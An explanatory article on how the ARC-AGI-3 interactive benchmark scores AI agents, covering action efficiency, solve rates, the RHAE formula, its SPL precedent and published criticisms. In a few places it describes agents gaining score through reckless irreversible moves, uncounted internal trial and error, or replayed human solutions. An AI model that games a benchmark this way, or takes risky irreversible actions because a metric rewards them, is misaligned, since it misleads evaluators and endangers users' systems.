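# Scoring AI agents by moves taken or by tasks solved in interactive reasoning benchmarks

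## Interactive reasoning benchmarks and the two ways to score them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare AI systems. Most benchmarks give the system a question with all the information it needs, and a program marks its answer right or wrong. An interactive reasoning benchmark instead puts the system, called an agent, in an unfamiliar environment, usually a small game. The agent makes a move, sees what changed, and keeps going this way until it succeeds or the tester stops the run. The tester can score only whether the agent solved the task, or also count how many moves the solution took.

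The ARC-AGI series (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus) includes both sorts of test. The AI researcher François Chollet published the original version in 2019, and *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes its format. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, in which one hidden rule turns the left grid into the right one. The solver then gets a new left grid and has two attempts to produce the matching right grid. The reasoning can be hard, but the solver has all the evidence from the start and cannot ask for more examples.

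ARC-AGI-3, the third version, removes that evidence. The ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize), a nonprofit that Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, released it on 25 March 2026. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summed up the format as no instructions, no rules and no stated goals. Players must now use moves to find out what the objects are, what the controls do and what winning looks like.

### The ARC-AGI-3 games

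*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the format. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. A language model receives the same grid as text, in rows of numbers. Nothing moves until the player acts. The game then returns a new grid, or a short series of them if something slides or falls across the screen.

The player has at most seven actions and a reset. Four actions correspond to up, down, left and right, though their effect varies from game to game. The fifth is specific to the game, such as rotating or picking up an object. The sixth clicks on a cell, chosen by its coordinates, and the seventh undoes the last move. Each game offers only some of these, and the player can see which. But according to ARC Prize's documentation, the player can't see which cells respond to a click, so a player who can only click has 4,096 possible moves on every turn.

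The prompt for the models opens with "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest only covers how to reply. Human testers got the same prompt. The designers allowed the games to draw on what small children already know: objects persist and collide, shapes have an inside and an outside, things fall and bounce, and some things chase a goal. They banned letters, digits, pictures of real objects, and conventions such as green for "go". They published the games under four-character codes and kept the working titles private, so that a name could not give away the aim.

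*ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (ARC Prize, 2025) describes three of the games, which were already public in 2025. They test whether the player can work out what to do from coloured cells. In ls20, the player crosses a map with a symbol that must first go through several transformations to match another symbol. In ft09, the player reproduces a pattern. In vc33, the player shifts volume between objects until each reaches a set height.

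Each game is a sequence of levels, and the public games have between six and ten. The first level is a tutorial, easy enough that a player choosing moves at random will sometimes finish it (in ls20 the chance is 1 in 355). Later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones, so a player who got through by luck tends to get stuck. Levels also differ in length. In vc33, level 1 takes fewer than five actions and level 6 takes about fifty.

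ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games in three sets. Anyone can play and study the 25 public games. ARC Prize uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models. They are called semi-private because these models run on their makers' servers, and ARC Prize acknowledges that some leakage is possible even though it requires the makers to retain no data. ARC Prize reserves the other 55 games, which are fully private, for its yearly contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions.

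Scores on different sets are not interchangeable, and it is unclear which set is harder. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper of April 2026 describes the public games as materially easier than the private ones. In its testing policy as of November 2026, ARC Prize describes the public games as harder than the semi-private set and expects higher scores on the semi-private set. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private one. That result fits the *ARC-AGI-3* paper's description better, but one model is not enough to settle the question.

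### Moves, solve rates and first contact

An action, or move, is one input that the environment receives and responds to, such as a press of "left" or a click on the cell at column 32, row 32. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* does not count anything that happens on the player's side, including reasoning and calls to other software. A model that writes ten thousand words before clicking has made one move, as has a person who looks at the screen for five minutes before clicking.

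Solve rate is the share of tasks an agent completes, however many actions it used. In the human tests that ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* covers, six of the twelve people who tried the game tr87 finished it, a solve rate of 50%. The rate depends on whether one counts games or levels. Only two of fourteen players finished bp35, but at least ten of the fourteen got through six or more of its nine levels.

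Action efficiency is a reference number of actions divided by the number the agent used on the same level. If the reference is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 has an efficiency of 0.5. ARC-AGI-3 takes its reference numbers from people playing each game for the first time. Its official score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), combines the square of action efficiency with the number of levels completed.

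Players use some actions to explore, which means finding out how the environment works, and others to execute a plan once they know. StochasticGoose, the agent that won ARC Prize's preview contest in 2025, was a small neural network that learned, as it played, to predict which actions would change the picture. In the game vc33, its exploration included nearly 350 clicks with no result before it began to use the cells that responded.

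Most runs do not divide neatly into exploration and execution, because a move that carries out a plan also tests it. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper instead estimates exploration by taking the fewest actions in which anyone beat a level on a first run and subtracting the fewest that a player who already understood the game would need. The difference is roughly the number of actions it takes to learn the game.

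That subtraction only makes sense if the player has never seen the environment before. On a second run, a player can skip the exploration, and the count then measures memory. ARC Prize demonstrated this by releasing a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people had made. To ensure that its human testers were new to the games, ARC Prize brought them to a test centre in San Francisco and gave each person one attempt at each game. It had more data from the 2025 preview, when more than 1,200 people played online, but didn't use it for standard scoring because some of them might have practised anonymously before logging in.

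### The software around the model

A language model takes in and puts out only text, so other software, called the harness, has to give it the grid, extract the chosen move from its reply, send that move to the game and control how much of the past the model sees on the next turn. NVIDIA (2026) uses the word for the whole system that governs a model's context, tools and stored state. ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* documents the simplest case, in which the model replies with the name of an action, plus two coordinates for a click, and the harness passes this to the game.

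ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, with no tools and no memory beyond the notes the model writes in its replies. The April paper promised an official leaderboard with no harness at all, but the minimal interface is a harness in the sense used here, and ARC Prize now calls it one. OpenAI examined how this interface affected GPT-5.6 Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The model reasons privately at length before each visible reply, and the harness discarded that reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. A single grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so the history could hold about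 forty grids at most.

The Provider Adapter harness, ARC Prize's other interface, uses the memory features built by a model's own maker. Reasoning persists from one move to the next, and when the record grows too long, the system condenses it (a process called compaction) instead of cutting off the start. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on identical terms and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with its maker's memory features. It reports both results, with labels. GPT-6 Astra's best semi-private score was 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter.

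Outside developers build harnesses that do much more. In Zeng and colleagues' harness, the model writes a game's rules as a working program, checks the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and plans its moves inside the program. Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) describes a contest entry that tests guesses in short batches of actions and saves the confirmed rules, the ruled-out guesses and reusable scripts to files. Another harness, PRO-LONG, let GPT-6 Astra run code. In the game tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote a maze solver and later added separate programs for combat and for the patrols.

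It is less clear how far such gains carry over from one game to another. In ARC Prize's early tests, a harness from Duke University raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of tr87 but left it at 0% on bp35. Researchers had built the early harnesses around three other games. A score reflects both the model and its harness, so a comparison of two models that leaves out the harness is hard to interpret.

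### Twelve moves or a hundred and twenty

In an invented level, three bars stand below a dotted line. Each bar grows when the player clicks a certain cell underneath it, and the level ends when all three touch the line. First-time human players typically need 12 actions. Agent A clicks on a bar, and nothing happens. It then clicks below the bar, which grows, does the same for the other two, and finishes in 12 actions. Agent B clicks all over the grid, occasionally hits a working cell, overshoots, restarts the level, and finishes in 120 actions.

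Both agents have the same solve rate, one level out of one. A's action efficiency is 12/12, or 1, and B's is 12/120, or 0.1. That difference matters to anyone choosing between the two, particularly for work where a wrong move breaks something.

The agents' equal solve rates also depend on how many actions the tester allows. On its official leaderboard, ARC Prize stops an agent at five times the human figure for a level, which here would be 60 actions. B would then have failed, and the solve rates would have differed. A solve rate with a cut-off is a crude measure of moves taken, but a generous enough cut-off lets almost any persistent agent pass the easy levels.

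But we can't tell from the number 12 how A solved the level. A may have drawn the right conclusion from two clicks, met a very similar game in training, or copied the level into a program and tried thousands of moves there, where they weren't counted. Nor can we tell from the number 120 whether B understood the game. B could have reached the end by trial and error without understanding anything, or it could have wasted a hundred moves, grasped the rule and played the last twenty perfectly, in which case it should do well on the next level. So when does counting actions show a difference that a solve rate misses, and when does it mislead?

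## The argument for counting moves

The case for counting moves starts from the definition of intelligence in François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). AI researchers at the time mostly compared systems by skill, such as how well they played a particular board game or video game. Chollet objected that developers can bring a system to almost any level of skill at one game by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data, and the system can still fail at the next game. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

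ARC Prize defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills. A learner in a new environment needs experience to acquire a skill, and ARC Prize measures that experience by counting actions. It concludes that an agent is more intelligent if it needs fewer actions the first time it encounters an environment. The weakest step in this argument is the assumption that the number of actions measures experience.

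### Skill per unit of experience

Chollet's formula has four ingredients. Skill is how well the system performs a task once it has learned it. Priors are the relevant information it has at the start, and experience is the relevant information it receives along the way. Generalisation difficulty is how far the final test departs from what the practice covered. For a single task, the formula is roughly:

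skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The full version averages this ratio over the possible courses of learning, weighted by their probability, and then over all the tasks, weighted by how much the evaluator values each one. Suppose two learners reach the same skill on the same task, and both start with priors of 0.2. One takes in 0.8 units of experience and the other 1.8. Their denominators, priors plus experience, are 1 and 2, so the first learner is twice as intelligent on that task, other things being equal.

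The units come from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length of the shortest program that produces it. One step of practice counts as experience to the extent that its data could shorten the part of the solution the learner still lacks, so irrelevant data and data already absorbed add nothing. Nobody can compute this quantity exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for a given output, so a benchmark needs a substitute that testers can count.

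Chollet offered the definition as useful for research and said it was not the only valid one. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, doubts that efficiency at acquiring skills captures the whole intuitive notion of intelligence, but accepts it as one manifestation of intelligence. That weaker claim is enough to justify counting moves, but not to justify the slogan "Intelligence is efficiency", which ARC Prize used when it introduced the measure in 2025.

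### From experience to moves

The original ARC tasks gave every solver the same few examples, so a tester could see who solved a task but not who could have solved it with fewer examples. In an interactive game, some players need more evidence than others, and a tester can measure the difference by counting their moves. ARC Prize describes action efficiency as a measure of "how much experience with an environment was required".

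Chollet also set conditions for a fair comparison. Both systems must be able to learn the same tasks, and they should start with similar prior knowledge and be compared at the same standard of skill. In ARC-AGI-3, that standard is finishing a level. The benchmark bans letters, digits and familiar objects to try to equalise prior knowledge, though a language model still starts with far more of it than any person.

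The *ARC-AGI-3* paper claims three advantages for counting actions. An agent that blindly tries options scores worse than one that works out how the environment behaves and plans accordingly. Fewer actions also mean the agent has used less data and met fewer hazards. Finally, testers can compare people and machines directly, because both play the same game with the same controls.

The 2025 preview contest shows how counting moves penalizes brute force. According to ARC Prize, an agent called Explore It Till You Solve It completed 12 levels in 278,158 actions and scored 3.64%. Fluxonian, which used a language model, completed only 5 levels, in 11,890 actions, and scored 8.04%. Counting completed levels would reverse their order. But a third agent, which crashed often, completed a single level in 79 actions and scored 3.70%, slightly more than the agent that completed 12. Completing one level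 in few actions hardly seems better evidence of intelligence than completing twelve in many. ARC Prize calculated these scores from preliminary human data, and the released version gives later levels more weight.

The paper treats data, time, computing power and risk as different resources, and calls its choice to combine them into one number an "opinionated decision". Because only moves count, the number barely reflects time or computing power. It does reflect data and risk, but it tracks them well only if every action involves the same amount of each.

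By Chollet's own definition, actions don't all provide equal amounts of data. He imagines a fast learner who absorbs everything useful in the first ten steps of a fixed course, and a slow learner who needs ninety more. Even if both complete all hundred steps, the formula counts only ten for the fast learner. A move count includes every move, even those that teach the agent little. In the invented level with three bars, agent A knew roughly what to do after its second click, and the other ten actions taught it very little. The total therefore depends on both how many actions the agent needed to learn and how long the task is. Dividing by a human's count on the same level removes much of the effect of task length, because a person who knows the rule still has to make those clicks.

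The move count also penalises useless exploration, which makes it better suited to agents than the definition behind it. Chollet's formula doesn't penalise a learner for going through useless data. That makes sense for a fixed course, where someone else chose the data. In a game, the player chooses, and StochasticGoose picked the hundreds of clicks that did nothing in vc33. ARC Prize regards good exploration as part of intelligence, so it has a reason to penalise bad exploration.

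### The precedent in robot navigation

ARC Prize modelled its score on an older one from robotics. By 2018, researchers were testing navigation robots in so many incompatible ways that some of them formed a working group to agree on a method. The group's paper, by Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, recommended a measure called Success weighted by Path Length (SPL). The tester puts a robot, usually a simulated one, in a building and gives it a goal, such as a point on a map or "refrigerator". Over N attempts, the score is:

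SPL = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ ÷ max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

For each attempt i, S is 1 if the robot succeeds and 0 if it fails, ℓ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and p is the length of the path the robot took. Taking the larger of p and ℓ keeps any attempt from scoring above 1.

Suppose the shortest path is 10 metres on each of four attempts. The robot reaches the goal in 10, 20 and 40 metres and fails once. The attempts score 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, so the SPL is about 0.44, while the solve rate is 75%. Different results can produce the same SPL. Anderson and colleagues note that a robot that succeeds half the time by perfect routes has the same SPL, 0.5, as one that always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary.

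Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020), in *ObjectNav Revisited*, listed other defects that specialists knew about but had not publicised:

- A robot that travels 30 metres and stops just outside the target zone scores 0, the same as one that never moves.
- Small errors in stopping can flip the score between 0 and nearly 1 on almost identical routes, so testers need a large number of attempts.
- Turning on the spot is free, so a robot can look all the way round before it sets off.
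- Long routes are more forgiving. One wasted metre lowers the score to 0.67 on a 2-metre route but only to 0.95 on a 20-metre route, which makes scores from different sets of buildings hard to compare.

To account for turning, Batra and colleagues suggested counting actions or energy instead of distance. Other researchers had the same idea, and their measure, Success weighted by Number of Actions, counts every turn and pause, though its reference still comes from the shortest path. ARC-AGI-3 also counts every input. It partly addresses the all-or-nothing problem by giving credit for each completed level, but an agent that nearly finishes a level gets no credit for it.

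*Success Weighted by Completion Time* (Yokoyama, Ha and Batra, 2021) replaced distance with time. Its score multiplies success by the fastest possible time for that kind of robot and divides by the time taken. The paper compared two navigation programs on the same robot in a real apartment, with the same top speeds. One had to stop before turning, while the other could drive in curves. The curving program took 48 seconds on average, compared with 74 for the other, but travelled 7.0 metres, compared with 6.8. The slower program scored slightly higher on SPL, 91 to 89 out of 100, while the faster one scored higher on the time-based measure, 57 to 37.

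The apartment test covered only twelve runs on two routes, and the SPL gap was well within the margin of error. The simulations were larger and showed the same reversal. On routes that every version completed, the stop-and-turn programs had SPLs of about 95 and the curving ones about 90, but the curving ones led by at least 88 to 72 when scored on time. Both scores were accurate, so which program looked more efficient depended on whether the score counted distance or time. The choice of what to count matters in the same way when a score counts actions.

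SPL remains in use despite these criticisms. *F2A-ObjectNav* (2026), which presents a system for finding objects, uses success rate and SPL as the standard measures, and specifies that path length means distance, not the number of operations. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) lists SPL as a key metric because it combines success and efficiency.

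### From the shortest path to a first attempt

The shortest path in SPL comes from a map that the robot doesn't have. In an unfamiliar building the robot must look for the refrigerator, and even a sensible search almost always makes its route longer than the shortest path. Anderson and colleagues therefore expected 0.5 to be a good score in a complex building that the robot had never seen. They suggested measuring the SPL of human subjects to determine more reliably what a good score would be.

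ARC Prize built that suggestion into the score by using people's first attempts as the reference. Suppose a player who already knows a level can finish it in 6 actions, and a typical newcomer needs 12. An agent that also takes 12 would score 0.5 against the shortest solution, as if it had wasted half its moves. It would get full marks against the human reference, which includes a normal amount of exploration.

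Using a human baseline instead of the shortest path has drawbacks. An agent can beat a typical person, though no robot can beat the shortest path, so the ARC-AGI-3 formula needs a cap to stop one very fast level from dominating the score. The human count also depends on whom the testers recruited, unlike the shortest path, which is fixed by the building. And an agent can now get full marks even when it could have done better. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra, on the Provider Adapter harness, used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline on average.

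### Where moves and learning come apart

Counting moves can rank a reckless agent above a cautious one. Suppose a level takes 12 actions and includes a push that the player can't undo. Checking first takes 4 more actions. Without a check, the push goes wrong one time in five, and the player has to replay the level, which takes another 12 actions. An agent that always checks uses 16 actions, while one that never checks averages 14.4 (12 + 0.2 × 12) and scores better. If a wrong push also did damage equivalent to 100 actions, the reckless agent's average would rise to 34.4 with the damage included, but its action count would stay at 14.4.

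Fewer actions do not always mean less risk, although the *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests they do. In 2019, Chollet listed risk as a separate consideration. He noted that the behaviour that teaches a learner fastest may also be more dangerous, although he thought that a learner who needs little information will often run less risk too. In the games, a fatal mistake only forces a restart, so recklessness is the right strategy. A reckless agent's move count is therefore a poor guide to how it would behave with a company's files.

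One contest entry may show the same pressure. ARC Prize describes a prize-winning program from 2026 that had an optional instruction to choose safe, reversible moves when the model was unsure. The program's best run had this instruction switched off, but this is weak evidence because all the other optional parts were off too.

Counting moves is also a problem when the task itself gives no reason to limit trials. An engineer with a free simulator may sensibly run a thousand quick trials instead of thinking for a day, but a move count would rank that engineer below a colleague who thought all day and ran three. The ARC-AGI-3 games also give players no reason to limit trials, and the prompt includes an instruction to win but no mention of the number of moves.

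ARC Prize could reply that the penalty on moves is deliberately artificial, because a tester who wants to find out how little evidence an agent can manage with has to penalise gathering it. That is a good reason to count moves, but it is a stronger one if the player knows about the penalty. When nobody has asked an agent to save moves, a high count may mean only that the agent saw no reason to save them. The human players were in a similar position, since the testers paid them a bonus for each game they solved and nothing for saving moves.

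When an agent tries out moves in a simulator it wrote itself, it receives no new data from the game. Those trials would not count as experience under Chollet's formula, so leaving them out of the move count fits the definition, however much computing they use.

Luck affects the count too. If a level offers two identical doors, and the wrong one adds 10 actions to the usual 20, an agent that guesses has an action efficiency of 1 half the time and 0.67 the other half. ARC Prize found at least one real level where an early choice could make the lowest action count unreachable, however well the player did afterwards. It responded by making the human reference less demanding. The designers had also screened levels to limit the chance of finishing them by random play, aiming for no more than 1 in 10,000, with some leniency for tutorial levels. But that screening doesn't remove luck from the action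 count, because an agent that understands most of a level can still save moves by guessing the rest correctly.

Anderson and colleagues partly addressed lucky successes in navigation by requiring the robot to signal "DONE" at the goal, so that a robot that merely wandered past it would fail. An ARC-AGI-3 level ends as soon as the player meets the winning condition, whether or not the player knows why. The main protection against luck is the number of levels, since a low count on one level means little. Each game has at least six levels, so the 55 semi-private games have at least 330, and most of the luck should cancel out over that many. Chollet's formula likewise averages over the courses that learning might take.

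A more serious problem for the argument is that agents can use the same number of actions but understand a level to different degrees. Suppose agent C explores for 14 actions, understands the level completely, and finishes in the 6 actions a perfect player would need. Agent D explores for 4 actions, understands only half of the level, and takes another 16 to finish. Both use 20 actions, and subtracting the perfect player's 6 leaves 14 for each, so that method of estimating exploration can't distinguish them either. On another level with the same rules, C might need 6 actions and D 16.

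In navigation, Anderson and colleagues proposed separating exploration from the test itself. The robot would explore for a fixed distance, such as 500, 1,000 or 2,000 metres, before the test began. Plotting the results against the distance explored shows how much exploration each robot needs to navigate well. Chollet's theory also separates training from evaluation. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper defends the single total on the ground that it covers both exploration and execution, but the total can't show which one an agent is bad at. The sequence of levels helps, because later levels build on earlier ones, so D should keep using extra moves where it failed to learn something earlier. A tester who wants to know what an agent has learned should therefore look at how its move counts change over a whole game.

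### Human efficiency and good reasoning

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, raise a more general objection. They accept that a solve rate can hide large differences in how many actions a person and a model take to solve the same task, but they argue that human-like efficiency is not a standard for good reasoning. An efficient run doesn't show what the agent learned, whether it could use that knowledge elsewhere, or whether it changed its mind for the right reason.

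One example comes from r11l, a game in which the player moves a purple object using two connected endpoints, one white and one dark grey. Clicking a black cell moves the white endpoint there. Suppose an agent concludes that the white endpoint can move and the grey one is fixed. It then clicks the grey endpoint, and the two swap roles. An agent that reasons from evidence should give up its belief that the grey endpoint is fixed but keep its belief that the white one can move. Another agent might learn nothing from the swap and keep clicking until something works. With some luck, both could finish in the same number of moves.

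Kim and Kim propose a direct test of the difference. The tester stops the run before the revealing click and continues it in four copies, each with the same computing budget. The first copy receives evidence against the agent's belief, the second receives evidence that confirms it, the third receives something irrelevant, and the fourth receives nothing new. If the agent is responding to evidence, it should revise its belief about the grey endpoint only in the first copy. Kim and Kim offer this as an illustration of the method and report no results from models.

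The best reply is that a human move count can be a useful unit without being a model of how to reason. An agent can match it by any method, including methods no person would use, but blind trial and error in the game takes too many moves. On a screen of 4,096 cells where 40 respond to a click, random clicking finds a responsive cell about once every hundred moves, and solving the level takes more than finding one. If an agent stays within the human range over hundreds of unfamiliar levels, the tester can be fairly sure that it isn't trying things until one works. Kim and Kim themselves regard efficiency measures as useful alongside tests like theirs.

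This reply answers only part of the objection. An agent can still do its trial and error internally, and its move count can be the same as if it had made a single good inference. Low counts are also better evidence of quick learning than high counts are of slow learning. An agent would struggle to get consistently low counts without learning quickly, at least in games that are new to it, but high counts can also come from caution, bad luck or no attempt to limit moves.

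The reply also helps less with ARC Prize's larger claim about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. That definition makes human efficiency the standard, and GPT-6 Astra met it in these games. ARC Prize still declined to call the model AGI, because the games are small and closed, with fixed rules and goals, unlike the real world.

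## How the ARC-AGI-3 score is calculated

ARC Prize calculates RHAE, the official ARC-AGI-3 score, in three stages. It scores each level by comparing the agent's action count with a human's, combines the level scores into a game score, and averages the game scores. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the agent took to finish it, then:

level score = min(1.15, (h ÷ a)²)

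An unfinished level scores 0. Later levels count for more: level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on up to the last level, n. The agent's weighted average for the game is:

Σ (level number × level score) ÷ (1 + 2 + … + n)

If the agent finished only the first k levels, its game score also can't exceed the completion ceiling:

(1 + 2 + … + k) ÷ (1 + 2 + … + n)

The game score is the smaller of these two numbers. The total score is the unweighted average of all the game scores, usually given as a percentage.

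ARC Prize added the square and the level weights to this formula on 9 March 2026, sixteen days before the benchmark came out. On 14 April, it raised the cap from 1 to 1.15 and added the completion ceiling.

### The reason for each step

ARC Prize compares action counts level by level because totals for a whole game would mostly reflect the longest levels. In vc33, an agent that overruns by 10% on level 6 wastes about five actions, as many as all of level 1 takes. Scoring by level also shows where an agent has trouble, and it gives the agent no reason to waste moves on an easy level just because it is still within budget for the game.

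The score squares the ratio to penalize inefficiency more heavily. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that a plain ratio would be too generous, because an agent that took twice as many actions as a person would get half marks. The table compares the two methods.

| Actions taken, as a multiple of the human baseline | Score without squaring | Score with squaring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.1 | 91% | 83% |
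| 1.5 | 67% | 44% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 33% | 11% |
| 5 | 20% | 4% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |

The paper also argues that squaring makes it easier to tell near-human agents from clearly worse ones. Squaring does widen the gap near human pace, where an agent that matches the baseline leads one that takes twice as many moves by 75 points instead of 50. But it narrows the gap between slow agents. An agent that takes five times as many moves as the baseline leads one that takes ten times as many by 3 points instead of 10.

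The cap deals with the opposite problem, where one very efficient level inflates the game score. If an agent found a trick that finished a 20-action level in 2 actions, its efficiency on that level would be 10. Without the cap, squaring would turn that into a level score of 100. In a five-level game, this result on the first level alone would give a game score of more than 600%.

At release the cap was 1, so beating the human baseline earned nothing extra, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported. ARC Prize then noticed that some people comfortably beat the baseline on every level but one and still fell short of 100%. In a five-level game, a player whose action count was well under the baseline on the first four levels but 10% over it on the last would have scored 94%. With a cap of 1.15, that player earns enough extra on the first four levels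 to reach 100%.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) lists both the new cap and a less demanding human baseline, which together raised the scores of people and AI by about half a point. On the same day, ARC Prize replaced 15 of the 25 public games with new versions. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) therefore warns against comparing scores from before and after that date, because a difference could come from the agent, the games or the formula.

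Early levels have low weights because they are easy and an agent can sometimes finish them by luck. The paper explains the weights using a five-level game, where the last level is worth a third of the score, but real games have at least six levels. In a six-level game, the first level is worth 5% of the score and the last is worth 29%. In a ten-level game, these fall to 2% and 18%.

With these weights, finishing half the levels also earns much less than half the marks. *OPINE-World*, a 2026 paper about an agent that learns each game's rules as a program, compares its agent with an earlier one called baseline1. In the game re86, baseline1 finished four of the eight levels before it ran out of budget, so the most it could score was 10/36, or 28%.

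ARC Prize needed the ceiling once it raised the cap above 1. Without it, an agent that finished four of five levels with the maximum score on each would get 77% for the game, although those levels carry only 67% of the weight. *Witness* (2026), a puzzle benchmark that borrowed the RHAE formula, explains that with the ceiling, fast play on one level can make up for slow play on another, but never for an unsolved level. *Witness* scores agents over as many as twenty levels, and an agent that missed only the last of twenty could still score 104% without the ceiling.

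*Workspace Optimization* describes DreamTeam, a system in which several language models share the work of playing a game. On its first run at the six-level game r11l, DreamTeam scored 47.62%, or 10/21, exactly the ceiling for finishing four levels. On its second run it also finished the last two levels and scored 88.62%.

Finally, the total is an average over games, so each game counts equally, however many levels it has. Each of the 55 semi-private games can add at most 1.8 points to the total. Since no game score can exceed 100%, an agent can't make up for a poor game with an exceptional one.

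### Whether the cap comes before or after the square

ARC Prize has published two versions of the cap. The equation in the April paper caps the ratio h ÷ a at 1.15 and then squares it, so a level can score up to 1.32. ARC Prize's documentation squares the ratio first and then caps the result at 1.15. If the human baseline is 100 actions, an agent gets the maximum score by finishing in 93 actions or fewer under the documentation's rule, and in 86 or fewer under the paper's equation.

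*OPINE-World* (2026) shows that the official scorer caps the score after squaring. ARC Prize's public scorecards list the action counts and the score for each level, so anyone can redo the calculation. Using this order, *OPINE-World* reproduced 1,296 level scores from five other systems' scorecards, and its recalculated totals matched the published ones to two decimal places. On every scorecard from after the April change, the level scores fitted a cap of 1.15.

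The equation in the April paper is probably a mistake, because the paper's text gives level scores a range of 0% to 115%. *Schema* (2026) and *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also apply the cap after squaring, as do the examples below.

### Finishing slowly or stopping early

Squaring can change which of two agents ranks higher. In a five-level game, for example, Agent A might finish every level but take twice as many actions as the human baseline on each, while Agent B matches the baseline on the first three levels and never finishes the fourth.

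A scores 0.25 on every level, so its game score is 25%. B scores 1 on levels 1 to 3, which carry 6 of the 15 units of weight, so its game score is 40%. B scores higher even though only A finished the game. Without squaring, A would score 50% and rank above B.

A can beat B under the official formula only if it takes less than about 1.58 times the human move count, because 1 ÷ 1.58² is 0.4. Without squaring, the limit would be 2.5 times. The level weights help A, because B would score 60% instead of 40% if all five levels counted equally.

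Whether B is the better agent depends on the purpose of the test. B learned the early levels as fast as a person, which is what ARC Prize wants to measure. But ARC Prize also says that the later levels require a fuller understanding of the game, and only A solved those. A tester who mainly wants to know whether an agent can cope with an unfamiliar game has good reason to prefer A. The formula favours B because its designers decided that an agent taking twice as many actions should lose three quarters of the marks, and they did not base that penalty on any measurement.

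When the benchmark came out, critics complained that a single score hides this trade-off. An agent that finishes every level of every game with five times as many moves as the human baseline scores 4%. An agent that matches the human baseline on the first level of a six-level game, and then gets stuck, scores 4.8% on that game. A reader needs the number of completed levels as well as the RHAE score to tell an agent that solves everything slowly from one that can barely play.

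Chollet replied that the formula was meant to discount brute force and reward solving the harder levels instead of the tutorials. He also called it fairly standard, because it was based on SPL, the robot-navigation score. But SPL doesn't square anything, so it isn't a precedent for the squaring in this formula.

momom2, in *momom2 s shortform*, made a harsher criticism. This forum user argued that the formula punishes any result below human level and ignores any result above it, which makes it "close to a binary metric". The first half of that is overstated. An agent that takes 13 actions where the baseline is 10 loses about 41% of the marks, which is a lot, but it still gets 59%.

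Han and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol with VISTA, a harness that lets a model look back at pictures of earlier moves. The model used 82% as many actions as humans in the game bp35 and 20% as many in m0r0, and scored 100% on both. Han and colleagues report total actions as well as the score, because the score alone can't distinguish between agents that all reach 100%.

Completing games can affect the score more than the dispute over squaring suggests. The OPINE-World agent scored 78.4% on the public games, compared with 63.7% for baseline1. Both agents completed 13 of the same games and used similar numbers of actions across them. OPINE-World used fewer actions in six of those games, and baseline1 used fewer in seven. Most of OPINE-World's lead came from completing seven games that baseline1 didn't.

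### Why uneven play scores better

Squaring also rewards inconsistency. Two agents might play a series of equally weighted levels, each with a human baseline of 10 actions. The first always takes 20 actions and scores 0.25 on each level. The second alternates between 10 and 30 actions, scoring 1 and 0.11, for an average of 0.56. Both agents average 20 actions per level, but the second scores more than twice as high.

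This happens because each action changes the score more near human pace. Going from 20 actions to 10 gains 0.75, while going from 20 to 30 loses only 0.14. Without squaring, the bias is milder but remains, and the steady agent would score 0.5 and the uneven one 0.67.

One of Han and colleagues' runs may show the effect. In ls20, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all seven levels in 1,135 actions, 1.46 times the human total of 776. If that ratio had been the same on every level, it would have scored 47%. It scored 75%, so it must have exceeded the human count by much more on some levels than on others, or mainly on early levels, which have low weights.

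The bias conflicts with ARC Prize's stated aim, though one could defend it on the ground that the uneven agent showed it can match a person on half the levels and the steady agent never did. ARC Prize's documentation justifies the cap by saying that the score should reflect "consistent performance rather than one standout run". The cap serves that aim when an agent uses fewer moves than a human, but squaring works against it when the agent uses more.

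The bias also rewards gambling. A guess that is equally likely to take 10 or 30 actions has a higher expected score than a safe method that always takes 20. This adds to the problem of luck, because an agent that often guesses can expect a higher score than one that works steadily, even if both average the same number of actions.

### What a score of 100% means

An AI can now score 100% without matching the human baseline on every level, because ARC Prize raised the cap from 1 to 1.15 in its April changes. Under the old cap, a single slow level made 100% impossible. When ARC Prize announced the changes, it still described a score of 100% as matching or beating the human baseline on every level of every game.

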